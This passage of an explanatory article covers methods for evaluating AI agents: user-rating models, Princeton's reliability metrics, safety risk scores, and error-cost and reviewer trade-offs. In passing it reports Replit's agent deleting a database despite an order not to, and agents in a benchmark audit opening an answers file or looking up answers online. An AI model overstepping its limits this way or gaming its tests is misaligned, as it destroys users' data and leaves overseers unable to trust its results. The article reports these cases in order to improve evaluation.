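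The weights may not carry over to other systems either, and Walker and colleagues warn against assuming they do. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE models predicted satisfaction much better for the TOOT system than for ANNIE, and could not distinguish between groups of users. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, tried the method on conversations between library users and librarians. Success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Counting how often the two people talked over each other when they were not discussing the task improved the predictions, presumably because this reflected rapport.

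### Star ratings for a coding agent

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) introduces PULSE, a modern counterpart to PARADISE. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions in which 15,000 users worked with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the user could rate it from one to five stars, but only 1,747 sessions, about 5%, received a rating.

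PULSE trains a model on the rated sessions to predict the missing ratings. The model uses 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent submitted code near the end of the session. The estimate of average satisfaction with one version of the agent is

$$\hat\mu = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are average predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose real ratings average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 3.9. The method made confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower in the study, which would otherwise have taken about 2.8 times as many ratings ($1/0.6^2$).

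This works only if the rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. The two groups were similar on most features, but users sent more messages in the rated sessions. If people who give up early rarely leave a rating, the estimate will be too high.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users' ratings favored Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching sets of tasks. A team that chose between them by benchmark alone could have picked the model its users liked less. Both models date from 2025, and the ratings don't show whether the users were right.

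### Twelve metrics without users

The reliability suite from Princeton doesn't depend on what users like, because it involves no users. Rabanser and colleagues took its four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- *Robustness* is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Each metric is a ratio like the one for fault robustness.
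- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do.

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and records the share of runs that pass, $p$. The task's score is

$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all the tasks.

With five runs per task, an agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always passes or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy on ten tasks. One passes the same six tasks every time, so its consistency is 1. The other passes each task in three of its five runs, so its consistency is 0.04.

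Outcome consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. In Princeton's table, the least accurate agent passes 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while GPT-5.5 passes 71.1% and has an outcome consistency of 0.71.

### An agent that always reports 60%

To measure predictability, the Princeton group asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. *Calibration* is 1 minus the expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues used for people's confidence. *Discrimination* is the AUC, which compares every successful task with every failed one:

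$$P_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the success had higher confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{successes} \times \text{failures}} .$$

The *Brier score* combines the two, with $c_i$ as the confidence on task $i$ and $y_i$ as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It reports 90% confidence on five and passes four of them, then reports 50% on the other five and passes two. Its confidence is 10 points too high in both groups, so its calibration is 0.90. There are $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a success and a failure. The success had higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so discrimination is $17/24$, or 0.71. Another agent also passes six tasks but reports 60% confidence on all ten:

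| Metric | Reports 90% or 50% | Always reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The agent that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Someone who has time to check five answers would find three of the four failures by checking the varied agent's 50% answers. With the other agent, they would have to choose at random and would find two on average. The Brier score, which the suite uses as its overall measure of predictability, differs by only 0.03 between these agents. A company that plans to check only the doubtful answers should look at discrimination directly.

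### Why safety stays out of the average

The suite's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the risk:

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}] .$$

A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task and judges whether the agent broke a rule, for example by refunding more than a customer had paid. Each violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule 6.4% of the time on τ-bench's airline tasks, and its violations had an average weight of 0.6. Multiplying these two figures gives a risk of 0.038, and subtracting the risk from 1 gives a safety score of 0.962.

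Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because rare disasters would barely change it. If an agent commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks, its safety score falls by 0.01, and an average of all four dimensions would fall by 0.0025. A rise of 0.03 in the metric for how steady its running costs are would offset that loss. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

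The safety score is still an average. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks has a risk of $0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, the same as an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 2.5% of tasks. A buyer would need the number of violations at each level of severity to tell them apart.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning before Replit's agent deleted a database. A severity analysis could have revealed destructive actions, and tests with reworded instructions could have shown whether the agent reliably obeyed an order not to delete the database. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the deletion and did not test the agent.

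### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

The Princeton group ran every task five times with each of 15 models, and also tested five rewordings of each task. Accuracy, averaged over τ-bench and GAIA, ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

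The dimensions did not improve together. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Just rewording the instructions made some agents do much worse. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

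Results also depended on the benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

The headline comparison needs some care because accuracy points and reliability points are different units. Most agents were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so part of the reliability score had little room to rise.

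The overall reliability score also tracks accuracy more closely than its slow rise suggests. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, the two have a correlation of 0.92. The Brier score helps explain this, because it can rise with accuracy even when an agent is no better at recognizing its failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task scores 0.43 if it passes 30% of them and 0.83 if it passes 80%. Discrimination alone has a correlation of only 0.53 with accuracy. So the separate metrics probably add more information to a task score than the overall reliability score does.

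In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability could also be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will continue at that rate, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

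The paper also reports other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do, and the researchers tested only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents may be less consistent in normal use.

The suite doesn't test whether agents repair their own errors. In a September 2026 review, Pan and colleagues keep the four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* covers whether someone can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, how long that takes, and how often a rollback works. *Governability* covers whether people can audit the system's decisions and limit them over time. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when a system that can't support its conclusion declines to answer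 or passes the case to a person. They don't score any agents on these proposed measures, and neither list includes appropriate reliance, which takes human participants to measure.

### One score, a profile or minimum thresholds

An evaluator can combine these measurements into a weighted score, publish them separately as a profile, or set a minimum for each. Four agents from Princeton's table show how the choice matters. The sixth-place agent is GPT-5.5, judging by its scores on the two benchmarks.

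| Reliability rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 99% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 96% |

A weighted score is convenient because it always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. If accuracy has weight $w$ and reliability has weight $1-w$, the top-ranked agent beats the one in third place when

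$$0.746w + 0.87(1-w) > 0.800w + 0.85(1-w),$$

which is true when $w$ is below about 0.27. A buyer who gives accuracy a quarter of the weight would choose one agent, and a buyer who gives it a third would choose the other. Neither weight is obviously wrong.

A weighted score also lets a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on any other. The agent in third place has the highest accuracy and the fewest violations in the table, but its discrimination of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. That matters a lot to a company that wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to its staff, though it may not matter to one that checks everything.

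A profile shows this weakness and lets each reader apply their own priorities. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to publish profiles alongside accuracy. But readers still have to make the decision themselves, and with twelve metrics, most sellers could find one on which their product leads.

Minimum thresholds can rule out most agents. If a company requires at least 70% accuracy, a discrimination of at least 0.70 and no violations in at least 95% of tasks, only two of the 15 agents qualify: the first-place agent and GPT-5.5. If it also requires an outcome consistency of at least 0.80, GPT-5.5 no longer qualifies. High accuracy can't make up for failing another requirement, and aviation authorities treat safety the same way.

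With a threshold of 0.70, an agent scoring 0.69 fails and one scoring 0.71 passes, although a few tasks could account for the gap. A threshold also doesn't show how far an agent exceeds the minimum, so it can't be used to rank agents that all pass. A company has to justify each threshold by what would happen below it, because a round number taken from someone else's table may have nothing to do with the company's own work.

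It makes sense to use these methods in sequence. A company can first set minimum standards for avoiding harm that no amount of good work would offset, such as deleting customer records, and then compare the agents that pass by the expected cost of their remaining errors. A published profile helps other buyers do the same with their own standards and costs.

### Ten errors or fifteen?

Ranking agents by the cost of their errors can reverse the order that a task score gives. Suppose agent A makes an error on 10 of 100 tasks and warns the user about two of them, while agent B makes an error on 15 and warns the user about 12. A scores 90% on a capability benchmark and B scores 85%, but A gives no warning for eight of its errors, compared with three for B.

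Let a flagged error cost 1, for the time it takes someone to redo the task, and let a silent error cost $c$. The total costs are

$$\text{A: } 2 + 8c, \qquad \text{B: } 12 + 3c .$$

B costs less than A when $12 + 3c < 2 + 8c$, which simplifies to $c > 2$. If a silent error is a typing mistake with $c = 1.5$, A costs 14 and B costs 16.5. If it is a payment to the wrong supplier with $c = 20$, A costs 162 and B costs 72.

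This score is also weighted, but its weights come from the consequences of errors, which a company can estimate from its own records. PARADISE takes its weights from how users felt at the end of a call.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If B also flags 20 tasks it did correctly, and each takes as long to check as a real error, its total rises to $32 + 3c$. B is then better only when $c$ exceeds 6. An agent could flag all its errors by flagging every task, so an evaluator has to count false alarms too.

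Flags also help only if people act on them, and this is where reliance enters the calculation. Suppose users act on a share $h$ of the flags, and an error whose flag they ignore costs as much as a silent one. The costs become

$$\text{A: } 2h + (10 - 2h)c, \qquad \text{B: } 12h + (15 - 12h)c .$$

If users act on three-quarters of the flags, B is better when $c$ exceeds 3. If they act on half or fewer, A is better however harmful a silent error is, because B's advantage in flagging no longer makes up for its extra errors. A company that never checked how its staff respond to warnings could therefore pick the wrong agent, even with exact figures for accuracy and disclosure.

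### With and without a reviewer

A person who reviews the agent's work before it takes effect can catch some of the silent errors, so the agent itself doesn't need to be as reliable. How much less reliable it can be depends on the reviewer.

Go back to the version without false alarms, in which users act on every flag. If a reviewer catches a share $v$ of the silent errors, each at a cost of 1, agent B is better when

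$$c > \frac{2 - v}{1 - v} .$$

The reviewer's ordinary working time is the same for both agents, so it cancels out. A reviewer who catches 90% of silent errors raises the break-even point from 2 to 11. Agent A would then be the better choice in most offices, because it makes fewer errors and hardly any get past the reviewer. But when Anthropic's research vendor planted a dangerous command among the permission requests, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. With $v = 0.136$, the break-even point is about 2.2, almost the same as with no reviewer. A company shouldn't relax its requirements just because a person is nominally in charge of approvals.

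An agent needs to be much more reliable when nobody reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They advise companies to set minimum reliability levels that an agent must meet before it leaves its test environment, much as aircraft must be certified before they carry passengers.

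Very high reliability figures are hard to verify. If an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability would therefore take about 3,000 passes in a row, and 99.999% would take about 300,000. For most companies, it is more realistic to restrict what the agent can do, make its actions reversible, and then test whether it recovers from errors.

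Some requirements also depend on the kind of work. High consistency is important for an agent that decides refunds, since two customers with the same claim should get the same answer, but high consistency would be a defect in an assistant that suggests story ideas.

### What a combined evaluation costs

Repeated runs are the most predictable expense. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks take 825 attempts per model, and testing five rewordings of each task adds at least 825 more. Tests with faults and changed data formats require further runs. Many companies could afford this for two or three candidate models on a small set of their own tasks, but not for every model on the market.

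Tests need maintenance as well. When the Princeton group audited its GAIA setup, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many had looked up the answers on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. In τ-bench, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it was rightly confident, and predictability improved for almost every agent once the group dropped the faulty tasks. The group also had to correct its first formula for outcome consistency after four readers pointed out that it scored any task zero if the runs disagreed, even four to one.

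Studies with human participants are harder to scale. PULSE needed 15,000 users to get 1,747 rated sessions, and star ratings are much easier to collect than evidence of whether people relied on the agent appropriately. Measuring appropriate reliance requires tasks with known answers, participants who resemble the real users, and enough agent errors to see how participants respond to them.

The results also go out of date quickly. The newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026, so the study doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *HAL*, a broader leaderboard from the same group, includes 26,597 agent runs on nine benchmarks but has paused adding new models. A new scaffold can matter as much as a new model. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on one HAL benchmark when the group ran it with Claude Code instead of the original scaffold.

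Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. When a company changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it should record the change and retest whatever the change could affect. Automatic tests are fairly easy to repeat, because the company can save its tasks and checkpoints and rerun them overnight. Tests of reliance take longer to repeat, because staff who have spent months with the old version bring their habits to the new one. If the old agent flagged most of its errors and the new one doesn't, staff may still assume that unflagged work is correct.
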